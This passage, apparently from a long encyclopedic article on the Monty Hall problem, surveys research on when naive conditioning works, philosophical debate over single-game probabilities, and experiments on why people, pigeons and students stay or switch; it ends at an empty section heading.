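When the host opens door 3, naive conditioning takes into account only that there is no car behind it and leaves out that the host opened it. From the 1980s onward, researchers in several fields worked out when this method gives the right answer. Philosophers also asked whether someone who will play only once has any reason to switch just because switching wins two games in three over a long series.

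### How the information came about

The psychologists Maya Bar-Hillel and Ruma Falk studied puzzles like Gardner's two-child problem in *Some teasers concerning conditional probabilities* (1982). Each puzzle asks for the chance that both members of a pair have some property, given that at least one does. Bar-Hillel and Falk argued that the difficulty lies in choosing which event to condition on, and that a model has to represent both the information and the procedure that produced it. For the Monty Hall problem, the model has to include both where the car is and which door the host opens.

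Nathan (1986) objected that they had applied mathematics to problems too ambiguous to have an answer, and wanted puzzle-setters to guarantee a unique solution beforehand. Bar-Hillel (1989), in *Discussion*, replied that real-life problems are seldom that tidy. That reply is fair, and it makes the procedure more important, because a solver who has to fill a gap in the story should at least know which gap matters.

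The statistician Glenn Shafer made this a general requirement in his 1985 paper *Conditional Probability*. He argued that updating by the usual rule requires a protocol, fixed in advance, for whatever a person might learn. In *Comment*, Shafer (2021) was still using the history of updating to explain its limits.

Philosophers reached much the same view by different reasoning. Fallis and Lewis invoke Rudolf Carnap's principle of total evidence, that people should base their probabilities on everything they know. Naive conditioning can violate this principle. Horgan concludes in *Essays on Paradoxes* that having reliably received a piece of information can be stronger evidence than the information itself.

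In *Monty Hall, Doomsday and confirmation*, Bradley and Fitelson ask only which hypothesis the evidence supports, so they avoid assumptions about the prior probabilities. The host's action favours door 2 over door 1 whatever the player believed beforehand. They find the same structure in the Doomsday argument, which treats a person's place in the order of human births as evidence about how many humans there will ever be.

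### When naive conditioning is safe

*Updating Probabilities*, a 2003 paper by the computer scientists Grünwald and Halpern, examines how often the shortcut works. It distinguishes a "naive space", which lists only the possible states of the world, from a "sophisticated space", which pairs each state with what the person might observe. For a player who has picked door 1, the naive space has three members, one for each position of the car. The sophisticated space has four, because the host can open either of two doors when the car is behind door 1.

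Each observation leaves some states open. If the host opens door 3, for example, the car may be behind door 1 or door 2. As with the urn, naive conditioning is safe only if an observation is equally likely under every state it leaves open. Statisticians call this condition coarsening at random, because the observation gives a coarser description of the truth, and which description it gives must not depend on which of the remaining states is true.

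The standard game cannot meet the condition for both of the host's possible actions. Suppose it did:

1. If the car is behind door 2, the host is certain to open door 3. Since opening door 3 leaves door 1 open as well, he must also be certain to open door 3 if the car is behind door 1.
2. If the car is behind door 3, the host is certain to open door 2. By the same reasoning, he must be certain to open door 2 if the car is behind door 1.
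3. He opens only one door, so he cannot be certain to open each of them.

The condition cannot hold for both doors, however the host chooses between two goats. If he always opens door 3 when he can, it holds for door 3 but not for door 2. When he opens door 2, the car is certainly behind door 3, but naive conditioning still gives door 1 a chance of 1/2.

Grünwald and Halpern prove a more general result. If there are two possible observations and both sometimes occur, the condition can hold for both only if the states that fit both have a total probability of 0 or 1. Here the only such state is the car being behind door 1, which has probability 1/3.

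The trouble comes from the overlap between possible observations. The urn example has no overlap, because a truthful "yes" to the question about blue leaves only blue, and "no" leaves red and white. Grünwald and Halpern show that the condition is guaranteed to hold, whatever the probabilities, only when no two possible observations overlap.

Overlapping observations can still satisfy the condition in special cases. Suppose the host opened one of the two goat doors at random before the player picked. Wherever the car was, he would open each of the other two doors with probability 1/2, so the condition would hold and the two closed doors would be equally likely to hide the car. The condition fails in the standard game because the host cannot open the door the player picked.

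The condition also holds if something unrelated to the truth decides which question gets an answer. Grünwald and Halpern describe a sensor chosen at random, independently of the state it measures, and the ignorant host works the same way. Statisticians rely on a similar assumption when some data are missing. Missing survey replies carry no information about the answers if they were lost by accident, but they do if people with low incomes are less likely to reply.

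*Robust Probability Updating* (2015) gives another example in which naive conditioning fails. Someone sees the result of a die throw and reports either that it is in the set {1, 2, 3, 4} or that it is in {3, 4, 5, 6}, choosing at random between the two reports if the number is 3 or 4. After the first report, naive conditioning gives each of the four numbers a chance of 1/4. But that report was certain if the number was 1 or 2 and had a chance of only 1/2 if it was 3 or 4, so the correct figures are 1/3 each for 1 and 2 and 1/6 each for 3 and 4. Together, 3 and 4 are like door 1, the player's door, in that they start with a chance of 1/3 and keep it.

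People do not always know the protocol, and sometimes they could not write one down. Grünwald and Halpern discuss a puzzle by the philosopher Bas van Fraassen about Judy Benjamin, a soldier lost in a region that is half Red territory and half Blue. She radios headquarters, which tells her that if she is in Red territory, the odds are 3:1 that she is in a particular part of it. To follow Shafer's advice, she would have to list everything headquarters might have told her and how likely each message was, which she had no reason to do before calling.

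A popular method for such cases picks the new probabilities that fit the message and, by a standard measure, differ least from the old ones. For Judy, it raises the chance of Blue above 1/2, as it would for any odds headquarters gave except even ones. This is uncomfortably close to the contradiction Bertrand found in 1889. *Robust Probability Updating* more cautiously looks for rules that suit someone who does not know how the informant chooses what to reveal.

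### Does a long-run frequency matter to someone who plays once?

Grünwald and Halpern stress that naive conditioning fails whether probabilities are degrees of belief or frequencies observed over many weeks of the programme. This distinction matters more to the other philosophical dispute, which began with Paul Moser and D. H. Mulder's 1994 paper *Probability in Rational Decision-Making*. They accepted that a player who always switches wins about two-thirds of a long series. According to Levy's *Baumann on the Monty Hall problem and single-case probabilities* (2006), they thought that this argument for switching became weaker as the series became shorter and gave no reason to switch in a single game. They thought the argument that the two closed doors have equal chances worked perfectly well for one game.

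The philosophers' version of the game offers the player an extra $100 for staying, so the disagreement affects what the player should do. If the chances are equal, staying is better, because it gives the same chance of a car plus $100. If the chances are 1/3 for staying and 2/3 for switching, switching has the higher average return when the car is worth more than $300.

Moser and Mulder also objected to the popular explanation that the 2/3 chance belonging to the two unchosen doors becomes concentrated on the one still closed. As Fallis and Lewis report it, the objection is that there was also a 2/3 chance that the car was behind either the player's door or the door the host was going to open, so that chance might just as well become concentrated on the player's door. This confuses "the door the host is going to open" with a particular numbered door. Doors 1 and 3 do have a combined chance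 of 2/3 before the host acts, but the door the host is going to open never hides the car, so that door and the player's have a combined chance of only 1/3.

Their main doubt is harder to answer by calculation, because it concerns whether the calculation applies to a single game. Levy compares it with an argument he attributes to Hilary Putnam, who credited the idea to Peirce. Someone can play one of two games, and only once. In the first, one door out of 100 hides a car, and in the second, 99 do. If probabilities mattered only over a long series, there would be no reason to prefer the second game. Hardly anyone would accept that, and whatever justifies choosing the second game should also justify switching, though by a smaller margin.

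It is also hard to say where a long series begins. Sprenger (2008), in *Probability, rational single-case decisions and the Monty Hall Problem*, asks whether a later version of this view requires 5 games, 50, 500 or infinitely many. Switching is already the better bet in a single game, which it wins two times in three. Over three games, switching wins more cars than staying 20 times in 27, or about 74% of the time. A longer series makes it more likely still that switching will come out ahead.

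Terence Horgan replied to Moser and Mulder in 1995, in *Let's Make a Deal*. He argued that single-game and long-run probabilities have to match, and worked out the answer from single-game probabilities alone, by applying the four cases in Gardner's table of prisoners to one game.

But Sprenger points out that the calculation assumes the car has a 1/3 chance of being behind each door in that particular game. Someone who rejects all single-game probabilities would reject that one too, so Horgan's argument cannot persuade them.

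### Baumann's two players

Peter Baumann did reject them, first in a 2005 paper, *Three Doors, Two Players, and Single-Case Probabilities*, and again in a 2008 reply to Levy, *Single-case Probabilities and the Case of Monty Hall*. He argued that neither staying nor switching has a probability of winning in a single game, so probability gives no reason to prefer either. He did not claim that the two choices were equally good.

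In his version, two players each secretly pick a door. If they pick the same door, the host behaves as usual. If they pick different doors, he opens the third, even if the car is behind it. If he reveals the car, both players may take it, and each gets a full prize. Otherwise, each decides whether to stay or switch without knowing what the other picked.

Suppose the car is behind door 1. The two picks can combine in nine equally likely ways. Switching wins in six of them and staying wins in five. These counts overlap because in two cases the host reveals the car and the player takes it under either plan. Without those two cases, switching wins in four of the remaining seven and staying wins in three.

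Sprenger doubts the figure of 4/7 because seeing a goat makes it more likely that the players picked the same door. Seeing a goat does raise that chance, from 3/9 to 3/7, but striking out the two cases already accounts for the increase. The seven remaining cases are still equally likely because the host is certain to reveal a goat in each of them.

Now suppose player A holds door 1, player B holds door 2, and the host opens door 3 to reveal a goat. Player A gives door 2 a 4/7 chance of hiding the prize because it is the door A could switch to, while player B gives it only 3/7 because it is B's original choice. Baumann holds that reasonable people with the same relevant information should give the same probabilities. He thinks the players have the same relevant information, so he considers their disagreement absurd and blames the assumption that a single game has probabilities at all.

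Writing out the host's protocol shows where the two numbers come from. In 900 hypothetical games, player A picks door 1, and player B's pick and the car's position are both random. The table counts the games in which the host opens door 3 and reveals a goat.

| Player B's door | Host's rule | Car behind door 1 | Car behind door 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door 1 | Open door 2 or door 3, whichever has a goat, or either at random if both do | 50 | 100 |
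| Door 2 | Open door 3, whatever is behind it | 100 | 100 |
| Door 3 | Open door 2, whatever is behind it | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 150 | 200 |

Player A cannot tell which row applies. Switching to door 2 wins 200 of the 350 games, which is 4/7. But if the players hold doors 1 and 2, only the second row applies. The host had to open door 3 wherever the car was, so seeing a goat there doesn't make either of the other doors more likely than the other, and each has a chance of 1/2. Someone who knew both picks would answer 1/2, and both players would change their answer to 1/2 if they told each other their picks.

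Baumann's argument fails this test. The players disagree because each knows only their own pick, and both of their figures are correct as long-run frequencies. Door 2 wins 4/7 of the games in which player A holds door 1 and sees a goat behind door 3, and 3/7 of the games in which player B holds door 2 and sees the same goat. These sets of games overlap but are not the same, so the conflict has nothing to do with playing only once.

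Baumann anticipated an objection based on the players' private picks. He answered that the players could forget which doors they had picked and still tell the host whether they wanted to switch, so the door numbers could not be relevant. Sprenger distinguishes two meanings of "relevant". A player can know that the other door has a 4/7 chance without knowing which door they picked, but must know their pick to tell that the other door is door 2. Players who forgot their picks and saw door 3 open would have to give doors 1 and 2 equal chances, so they would no longer have the disagreement that Baumann's argument needs.

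Baumann concedes in a note that it matters whether the other player has picked the same door. That is almost the missing information, since player A could work it out from player B's pick and neither player has been told.

Levy tried to remove the conflict differently, by arguing that a second player makes the two closed doors equally likely to hide the prize. This is true when the players know they picked different doors, but not when they don't know whether they did. Sprenger's reply requires no counting. If both players picked the same door, the host is playing the standard game and switching is better. If they picked different doors, switching and staying are equally good, so a player who cannot rule out either case should switch.

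### What supports the answer in one game

Refuting Baumann does not by itself show that a single game has probabilities. Levy thinks the usual defence of switching gets the explanation backwards. If one king and two queens lie face down, he argues, a player draws the king in about a third of many attempts because the chance is 1/3 each time. Levy attributes that chance to what he calls, borrowing a term from Moser and Mulder, the causal structure of each attempt: only one card is a king, the player has no clue which, and only one of three guesses can succeed.

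Baumann compares this to explaining sleep by "dormative powers", and Sprenger cannot see what is causal about it, since it seems to depend mostly on the player's lack of evidence. Levy also appeals to common sense, arguing that anyone who has reason to drive safely in general has reason to drive safely on this stretch of road. Baumann replies that people who refuse to switch often claim common sense too.

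Ignorance alone may not be enough to fix the probabilities. Sprenger notes that the minimal rules of rational belief would allow a player to start with chances of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 for doors 1, 2 and 3. If that player picked door 1 and the host opened door 3, the odds on doors 1 and 2 would be even (1/2 × 1/2 to 1/4 × 1), and switching would gain nothing. Sprenger thinks that adding a rule to spread belief as evenly as the evidence allows would be too strong, because it produces exact probabilities even where people have almost no information.

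He relies instead on the Principal Principle, formulated by the philosopher David Lewis. Someone who knows the objective chance of an event, and has no better information about it, should be exactly that confident that it will happen. It would be very odd for someone who knows only that an atom has a 50% chance of decaying in the next hour to be more than 50% confident that it will. The rules of the puzzle give each door an objective chance of 1/3 of hiding the car, so the player should start from 1/3 in this game as in any other, and can then use Bayes' theorem to work out the probability of winning by switching.

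This reply is the most convincing, because it assumes little beyond what people already accept about coins and dice. It leaves open whether a television studio contains any objective chances. Sprenger answers that the puzzle describes an idealised game, and that whether the real programme resembled it is a separate question. The reply needs less idealisation if the player follows the minimax argument and picks the first door by rolling a fair die, because the die supplies the objective chance.

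## Experiments on a single choice: why people stay, 1995 to 2018

In 1995 the American researchers Donald Granberg and Thad Brown put the puzzle to 228 people, and only 13% of them switched. Granberg later compared several countries and found that between 79% and 87% of people stayed, according to *Why Humans Fail in Solving the Monty Hall Dilemma*, a review of the experiments by Saenen, Heyvaert and colleagues (2018). In *Responses to Modified Monty Hall Dilemmas*, Watzek, Whitham and colleagues (2018) report that an average of 85.5% stayed across 13 studies of the standard puzzle.

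Many experimenters also ask people for their chance of winning, and the usual answer is 1/2 whichever door they take. That belief is wrong, but it doesn't explain why they stay. Someone who thinks the two doors are equally likely has no reason to prefer either, so roughly half of these people should switch if nothing else were involved. *Reasoning and choice in the Monty Hall Dilemma (MHD)* (Tubau, Aguilar-Lleyda and Johnson, 2015) therefore considers both mistakes about probability, which make the doors seem equal, and feelings about the first choice, which then keep people from giving it up. Mueser and Granberg found that most people still stay, and still say 1/2, when the host announces in advance what he will do, so unclear rules are not the main cause of either the staying or the wrong answer.

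### Where the answer 1/2 comes from

With three doors, it is hard to tell how someone arrived at 1/2. They may believe that any two options are equally likely, or they may have divided the number of cars (one) by the number of closed doors (two). In *Partition–Edit–Count* (2004), Fox and Levav used a card game in which these two lines of reasoning give different answers.

An experimenter shuffled five cards, one of which was an ace, dealt two to the participant and kept three. Participants won a dollar if they held the ace at the end. The experimenter announced that he would look at his own cards and turn up none, one or two cards other than the ace. He did so, asked for the probability that he held the ace, and offered to trade hands. He could always find two cards other than the ace to turn up, so the probability was 3/5 however many he showed. The 104 participants were visitors to the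 student centre at Duke University, and each played one version.

| Cards turned up | Participants | Typical estimate that the experimenter had the ace | Share who traded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | 3/5 | 58% |
| One | 35 | 1/2 | 23% |
| Two | 33 | 1/3 | 15% |

Most people in each group gave an estimate exactly equal to the number of the experimenter's cards still face down, divided by the total number still face down. If they had treated the two hands as equally likely, they would have said 1/2 every time. Fox and Levav conclude that people divide the possibilities into cases that seem equally likely, eliminate those they can rule out, and count the rest, which is a form of naive conditioning.

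The first row of the table also shows that some people know the better choice but don't make it. When the experimenter turned up no cards, 81% of participants correctly said that he had a 3/5 chance of having the ace, but only 58% traded for his hand.

In a second experiment, with 126 people, the experimenter always identified two of his cards that were not the ace. He turned them over for half the participants and only pointed to them for the others. Both groups got the same information, but 26% gave the correct answer of 3/5 when he pointed and only 8% when he turned the cards over. People seem to forget about cards more easily once they are lying face up to one side. The proportion who traded was 18% when he pointed and 9% when he turned the cards over, a difference that could be due to chance.

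Franco-Watkins, Derks and Dougherty had independently found much the same rule in *Reasoning in the Monty Hall problem* (2003). They varied the numbers of prizes and doors, and people's estimates matched the number of prizes divided by the number of unopened doors.

Counting cases works only if they start out equally likely. In *Equiprobability principle or “no change” principle*, Burns (2017) tested what people do when the cases are not equally likely. Students read that the car was behind door A 30% of the time, door B 60% and door C 10%. Burns asked them to imagine that they had picked door A and the host had then opened another door to reveal a goat. There were 266 usable answers after Burns excluded students who had seen a similar question before.

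Switching wins 80% of the time if the host leaves door B closed, and 40% if the host leaves door C closed. Someone who believes that two options must be equally likely would say 50% in both cases. Someone who rules out the open door and rescales the probabilities of the other two would say 67% for door B (60 out of 90) or 25% for door C (10 out of 40).

Only 14% of the students said 50%. About half either rescaled the door's original percentage or repeated it unchanged, and just four gave the correct figure. The students who rescaled did better than the others on a short test of whether people question an obvious answer, so naive conditioning is not just a sign of carelessness.

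This suggests that most people who say 1/2 in the standard puzzle leave the doors' equal starting chances as they were, rather than applying a rule about pairs. That fits what Wilcox calls likelihood neglect. It also makes "equiprobability bias", a popular name for the error, a little misleading. Gauvrit and Morsanyi (2014), in *The Equiprobability Bias from a Mathematical and Psychological Perspective*, define the bias as a tendency to expect every random process to give each outcome the same chance. But one of their examples shows that people notice unequal chances when they can see the unequal numbers behind them. A teacher draws a name from a hat in a class of nine boys and six girls. Of 53 students with no special training, 89% correctly said that the winner was more likely to be a boy, although 96% of them wrongly treated the outcomes as equally likely in Gardner's two-child problem.

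Baratgin and Politzer (2010), in *Updating*, trace the mistake to how people understand the host's message. In their example, a friend takes a fruit at random from a basket of two bananas, two apples and a pear, and reports that it is not a banana. The basket has not changed, but the chance that the fruit is the pear has risen from 1/5 to 1/3. Baratgin and Politzer call this kind of revision focusing. If the friend had removed the bananas before choosing, the basket itself would have changed, and they call revising beliefs to fit such a change updating. The answer is 1/3 either way, so confusing the two does no harm in this example.

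Baratgin and Politzer argue that people treat the open door as changing the game from three doors to two, so they work out the chances afresh. To test this, they used three hollow tubes, one of which contained a ball. After the experimenter opened an empty tube, they asked people for the chance that their own tube held the ball. Saenen and colleagues, who list samples of 47 and 100 students for these experiments, report that the answer was overwhelmingly 1/2. In two further experiments, Baratgin and Politzer made the structure of the puzzle and the meaning of the message explicit, and the most common answer became 1/3.

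Their account explains how a sensible person can arrive at 1/2, but it does not make 1/2 the correct answer to a different question about the same host. If he followed the same rules but made door 3 vanish instead of opening it, the odds would still favour door 2.

A computer game played by 108 students gives the idea some further support. According to Saenen and colleagues, Howard, Lambdin and Datteri found that players switched most often when the empty box stayed on the screen labelled "empty", and least often when it disappeared. In Fox and Levav's study, pointing had a similar effect on estimates. Both results also fit the simpler explanation that people forget what they can no longer see.

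Some people are confused before the host does anything. Tubau and colleagues report that only about half of undergraduates understood that the two options they had not chosen had a 2/3 chance of including the prize, and a common answer was 1/2. In a card version, only 25% could give the probability that at least one of the two unchosen cards was not the ace, which is 1 because there is only one ace. A player who does not know this cannot see why the host gives no information about their chosen card by showing a losing one.

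### Why people keep their first choice

Gilovich, Medvec and Chen argued in 1995 that people stay because they expect to regret losing by switching more than losing by staying. A player who switches away from the car gives up a prize they already had, while a player who stays with a goat only made a bad guess at the start.

Stibel, Dror and Ben-Zeev (2008), in *The Collapsing Choice Theory*, tested the idea by removing the first choice. In their ordinary version, students read about three boxes, one containing $20 and the others $1 each, and were asked to imagine that they had picked box 3 and that the host had opened another box and revealed $1. In the altered version, one box stood on table A and two on table B. The host opened a $1 box on table B, and the student then chose between the two closed boxes. The box on table A had the same 1/3 chance of holding the $20 as a player's first pick,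 because the host was never going to open it. Stibel and colleagues also wrote both versions with 100 boxes, of which the host opened 98.

| Version | Students who took the better box |
|---|---|
| 3 boxes, with a first pick | 1 of 16 |
| 3 boxes, no first pick | 16 of 32 |
| 100 boxes, with a first pick | 8 of 16 |
| 100 boxes, no first pick | 22 of 29 |

With three boxes and no first pick, the students split evenly between the two remaining boxes, as one would expect of people who think the chances are equal and have no attachment to either. Their beliefs about the chances had hardly improved. Of the 12 who took the better box and gave a probability, nine said 1/2 and two gave the correct figure.

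The first pick matters, even when it is imaginary, but it is less clear whether regret is the reason. Stibel and colleagues did not measure regret, and the students with a first pick came from a different university from those without one. Putting two boxes together on a table may also have helped, by making them look like a group. Removing the first pick also removes other possible reasons for staying. People may feel that a door they chose is luckier than the others (the illusion of control), or value something more once it is theirs (the endowment effect).

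The five-card game suggests that the illusion of control cannot be the only cause. Its participants had not chosen their cards, yet many refused to trade a hand they knew was worse. Regret and ownership could both explain this.

Tubau and colleagues describe an even simpler test, in which the host opened nothing and players could exchange their one door for both of the others. This choice requires no reasoning about the host, and two doors are clearly better than one. Over ten rounds, players still kept their single door 42% of the time, compared with 59% under the standard rules. Adams had explained the puzzle with the same exchange, but he overestimated how often people would choose the two doors.

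Despite this attachment, people respond to a large difference in the doors' chances when they can see it. In Burns's experiment with unequal doors, 86% switched when the other closed door had started with a 60% chance of hiding the prize. A third switched when that door had started with a 10% chance, which was a mistake. Burns suggests that the students had less reason than usual to stay because the instructions had picked their first door for them.

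### More doors, and less room to think

Stibel and colleagues' experiment with 100 boxes was a fair test of whether adding options makes the answer obvious, as vos Savant's million doors and Gardner's full deck of cards are supposed to do. Half of the students still kept a box that had one chance in 100 of being right. The median probability estimate was 1/2, as it was with three boxes. Of the six students who switched and gave a probability, four said 1/2.

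Stibel and colleagues attribute the increase in switching to the limits of working memory, the small amount of information a person can keep in mind at once. People can think about two unchosen boxes separately, but they find it easier to group dozens of boxes as "the others". They then give the last closed box some of the weight of the whole group, and lean towards it without revising any probability.

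This theory predicts a jump in switching once there are too many boxes to keep in mind, which the researchers expected at about seven. In a second experiment, 152 students read versions with five to ten boxes. Switching rose with the number of boxes, and the jump appeared at eight in statistical comparisons that grouped several versions together. A direct comparison of seven boxes with eight did not quite show a reliable difference. The evidence for a jump is therefore rather weak, though the general rise is clear.

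The next experiment filled people's memory in a different way. Five of the 36 adults who answered the ordinary three-box puzzle online switched, compared with 23 of another 46 who had to remember seven shapes while they answered. Most of those 23 still put the probability at 1/2.

De Neys and Verschueren (2006) had found the opposite. In their study of 239 students, those with greater working memory capacity were more likely to switch. When they gave 102 students a second task that took up part of their working memory, fewer switched. Saenen and colleagues favour this result because Stibel and colleagues used an internet survey and did not require participants to work on the memory task while solving the puzzle.

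There may be a simpler reason for the conflict. De Neys and Verschueren let people answer that switching makes no difference, while Stibel and colleagues made them choose. If a busy mind makes people stop caring which box they take, forcing them to choose would push the share who switch towards one half, and exactly half did switch (23 of 46). When people could instead answer that it didn't matter, the share who switched would not rise. On this reading, the shapes weakened people's attachment to the first box without improving their reasoning. Lumping boxes together can hardly have been the cause, since there were only three.

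Guessing does not explain everything, because 22 of the 29 students who saw 100 boxes and had no first pick took the better one. *Inhibitory control in a notorious brain teaser* (2015) describes an experiment in which Saenen and three colleagues hid a toy under one of 3, 10 or 50 cups and tested 385 pupils and university students. After ten rounds, people who had played with 10 or 50 cups were more likely to give the right probabilities than those who had played with three. They had real cups and some practice, though, while Stibel's students had only a written story. Watzek and colleagues found that people who read the puzzle mostly stayed, however many doors it had. Extra doors may therefore help mainly when people can watch the host avoid the prize.

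### Three boxers

Burns and Wieth (2004) thought the standard story makes it hard to see how the host's action comes about. They replaced the doors with three boxers. One is sure to beat either of the others, who are evenly matched, but nobody knows which boxer he is. A gambler bets on boxer A. Boxers B and C then fight, and B wins. B will now fight A, and the gambler may move the bet to B.

Before the first fight, each boxer has a 1/3 chance of being the champion. If A is the champion, B and C are evenly matched, so B wins half the time. If B is the champion, he is certain to win. If C is the champion, B cannot win. These are the same likelihoods as for the host who opens door 3, so if B wins, he is the champion with probability 2/3 and the gambler should switch. The loser of the first fight corresponds to the door the host opens, and A, who sat that fight out, corresponds to the door the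 host could not open.

The story illustrates what researchers who study causation call a collider, an effect with two independent causes. The causes become linked when someone knows the effect has occurred. For example, a car may fail to start because the battery is flat or because the tank is empty. In general, a driver can't learn anything about the tank by checking the battery. But once the car has failed to start, finding that the battery is fine makes an empty tank more likely.

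In the game show, the causes are the player's pick and the position of the car, and the effect is the door the host opens. The player picks without knowing where the car is, so before the host opens a door, the pick gives no information about the car's position. But if Pynes's late television viewer saw door 3 open and then learned that the player had picked door 1, the probability that the car is behind door 2 would rise from 1/2 to 2/3. Burns and Wieth argued that people miss this link because they know their pick cannot move the car and conclude that it cannot give them any information about where the car is.

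They tested the idea in four experiments with about 1,600 students. More people switched in the boxing story than in the one with doors, and Burns reports that 51% saw that switching was better in one boxing version. Students who read about a competition also answered more questions correctly about how the process worked, and those who answered these questions correctly were more likely to solve the puzzle in either version. This is evidence that understanding the causes matters, not just the new setting.

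The students' probability estimates improved much less. Most of the students who saw that switching was better still put the chance of winning at 50%. According to Tubau and colleagues, fewer than 20% could give the correct probabilities even in the best version, compared with about 2% in the version with doors.

Some people may have backed the boxer who had just won a fight because he looked strong, without thinking about who had fought whom. The story also has no host whose motives a player might suspect. Someone can answer the boxer version correctly and still not see how it relates to the original puzzle. The blog post *Josh Miller’s alternative, more intuitive, formulation of Monty Hall problem* (2019) raises a similar doubt about a version in which the players compete in matches and one of them is a professional. The writer finds it cleaner than the original but wonders whether it is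 too different from the door puzzle to make that puzzle less mysterious.

### What 26 articles add up to

Saenen and colleagues reviewed 26 articles published between January 2000 and February 2018. They arranged the proposed causes by the stage of the game at which each might mislead someone, and concluded that any one of them is enough to prevent a good answer. Many people therefore still stay when a single cause is removed. This is plausible, but almost any result would fit such a long list of causes, and they do not estimate how much each one contributes.

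The most consistent finding is that people's choices are easier to change than their beliefs. More options, a competition or repeated play can raise the switching rate, while most people still say the chance of winning is 1/2. Some kinds of training have improved both the switching rate and people's answers about the probability.

Most explanations of why people answer 1/2 are compatible. People may count the remaining options because they treat the open door as a new situation. Baratgin, in *Updating our beliefs about inconsistency*, argues that the shortcuts other psychologists have proposed can be restated in terms of updating. Burns and Wieth's account is compatible with both explanations, because someone who sees no connection between their pick and the host's action has no reason to do anything but count. The idea that people regard any two options as equally likely fits the evidence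 less well, since it gives the wrong prediction for both the five cards and Burns's unequal doors.

Regret, ownership and the illusion of control explain why people who see the chances as equal prefer to stay. They can operate alongside any of the mistakes about probability. The three explanations are compatible, but each could account for much of the same behaviour, and few experiments separate them. The direct conflict is over working memory, where Stibel and colleagues' theory implies that people who can keep more in mind should switch less, but De Neys and Verschueren found that they switched more.

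Nearly all of this evidence comes from students. The exceptions in the review include ten physicians and 16 preschool children. The review also labels Stibel's 82 online participants as students, although they were recruited from the general public and their average age was about 34. Most of the studies gave each person a single game, which makes it hard to tell a firm preference from a passing guess. About half of the articles recorded only what people chose, so they cannot show whether a change that increased switching also improved people's understanding of the probabilities.

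The review covers only peer-reviewed articles in English. It leaves out Granberg and Brown's study and the 1995 work on regret because both appeared before 2000. Journals also tend to publish experiments that find an effect, so unsuccessful attempts to help people may never have been published.

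## Repeated play by people, pigeons and monkeys, 1998 to 2018

A person who answers the puzzle once can't see how often switching wins. Someone who plays many times can find out by keeping score, without knowing any probability theory, but a few games may not be enough. Even if a player learns after every game where the car was, there is about a 21% chance that switching will not be ahead of staying after ten games. After 30 games the chance is about 4%.

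The economist Daniel Friedman studied repeated play in *Monty Hall's three doors* (Friedman, 1998). His players wrote down the results of each round, and he calculated how much more each would have earned so far by always switching than by always staying. Tubau and colleagues list his experiment among those in which people switched more often with practice, and among the few in which larger payments helped.

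### Thirty games for money

Friedman later returned to the question with three colleagues in *Dissecting the Monty Hall Anomaly* (James, Friedman and colleagues, 2018), which replaced the doors with a die that had two blue, two red and two yellow faces. The experimenter rolled it under a cup, the player named a colour, and the experimenter named a different colour that had not come up. After the player stayed or switched, the experimenter showed the die, so even players who stayed could see whether switching would have won. Each of the 77 students played 30 rounds, in three sets of ten, and earned 70 cents for every win. Over 30 rounds of the ordinary game, a player who always switched could expect $14 and one who always stayed $7.

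Fourteen students played the ordinary game in the first and last sets, with a different version in between. They switched 38.6% of the time in the first set and 37.9% in the last. Another 13 played the ordinary game only in the middle set, after ten rounds of another version, and switched 58.5% of the time. These groups are small, but the first group's lack of improvement is discouraging, since most of the 14 had seen plenty of evidence for switching by the last set.

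In some of the other versions, the experimenter did not rule out a colour, but told players that switching would win if either of the other two colours had come up, much like Adams's offer of two doors for one. Average switching rates in these versions ranged from 78% to 92%. James and colleagues conclude that players go wrong mainly because they revise the probabilities incorrectly. They found no sign that attachment to the first choice mattered, because students switched no more often when a second die picked their first colour for them. This is hard to reconcile with the evidence from single games, although those students had no first pick.

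In *Learning to open Monty Hall's doors*, Palacios-Huerta (2003) used Friedman's task to look for differences between players. More able students were more likely to switch at the start and learned faster. Larger payments and contact with other players also helped.

### Six pigeons

Herbranson and Schroeder, in *Are Birds Smarter Than Mathematicians?* (2010), gave the game to six hungry pigeons. Each bird stood in a chamber with three pecking keys and a feeder. At the start of a trial, a computer chose one key at random as the prize and lit all three in white. The bird pecked one, and all three went dark for a second. The computer then lit two keys in green, leaving dark one that was neither the bird's choice nor the prize. If the bird then pecked the prize key, it got about three seconds' access to grain. Pecking the same key twice counted as staying, and pecking a different one as switching.

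The birds worked up to 100 trials a day. They switched 36% of the time on the first day and 96% on the thirtieth. On the last day, each bird switched between 93% and 100% of the time.

Perhaps people would also learn with enough practice and no story about a game show. Granberg and Brown had already given people 50 games, and by the end they were switching about half the time. Herbranson and Schroeder gave 12 students 200 trials each on a touch screen, with white and green squares in place of the keys. They told the students to earn as many points as they could but did not explain how the computer chose which square to remove.

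Six of the students played the standard game. The other six played a reversed version, in which the computer placed the prize only after the first choice and gave that choice a 2/3 chance of being right. This made staying the better strategy. A second group of six pigeons also played the reversed version. The table gives the switching rates.

| Players | Version | Better policy | At the start | At the end |
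|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pigeons | Standard | Switch | 36% | 96% (day 30) |
| Students | Standard | Switch | 57% | 66% (last 50 trials) |
| Pigeons | Reversed | Stay | 30% | 4% (day 15) |
| Students | Reversed | Stay | 30% | 28% (last 50 trials) |

### What matching costs

By the end, the students switched about as often as switching wins, which is 67% of the time in the standard game and 33% in the reversed one. Psychologists call this probability matching, which means choosing each option about as often as it wins. Players who do this win less often than those who always choose the better option.

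Suppose someone plays 900 standard games and switches in 600 of them. Switching wins two-thirds of those, or 400, and staying wins a third of the other 300, or 100. The total is 500 wins out of 900, or 5/9, compared with 600 for a player who always switches. In general, a player who switches a fraction *s* of the time, without any clue to where the car is, wins this often:

chance of winning = (1 + *s*) / 3

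Over the students' 200 trials, matching would win about 111 points and always switching about 133.

Saenen and colleagues suggest that people who match may be looking for a way to win every time. If the prize followed a hidden pattern, a player who found it could win more than 2/3 of games. Someone who always switches has to stop looking for a pattern and accept losing a third of the games.

These students may not have been matching, however. Only six played the standard game, and the 95% confidence interval for their final switching rate ran from 45% to 86%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. The 66% average could also have come from a few students who nearly always switched and others who chose at random. Saenen and colleagues point out that direct evidence of matching requires data on each person's choices.

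The comparison with the pigeons is also uneven. The birds took an average of 25 days and over 2,000 trials to settle into a steady pattern, while the students stopped at 200 trials. The students had changed little after the first 50 or so, which suggests that they had stopped learning, but nobody knows what they would have done after another 2,000. They were also playing for points, while the pigeons were playing for food.

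### Other pigeons, small children and monkeys

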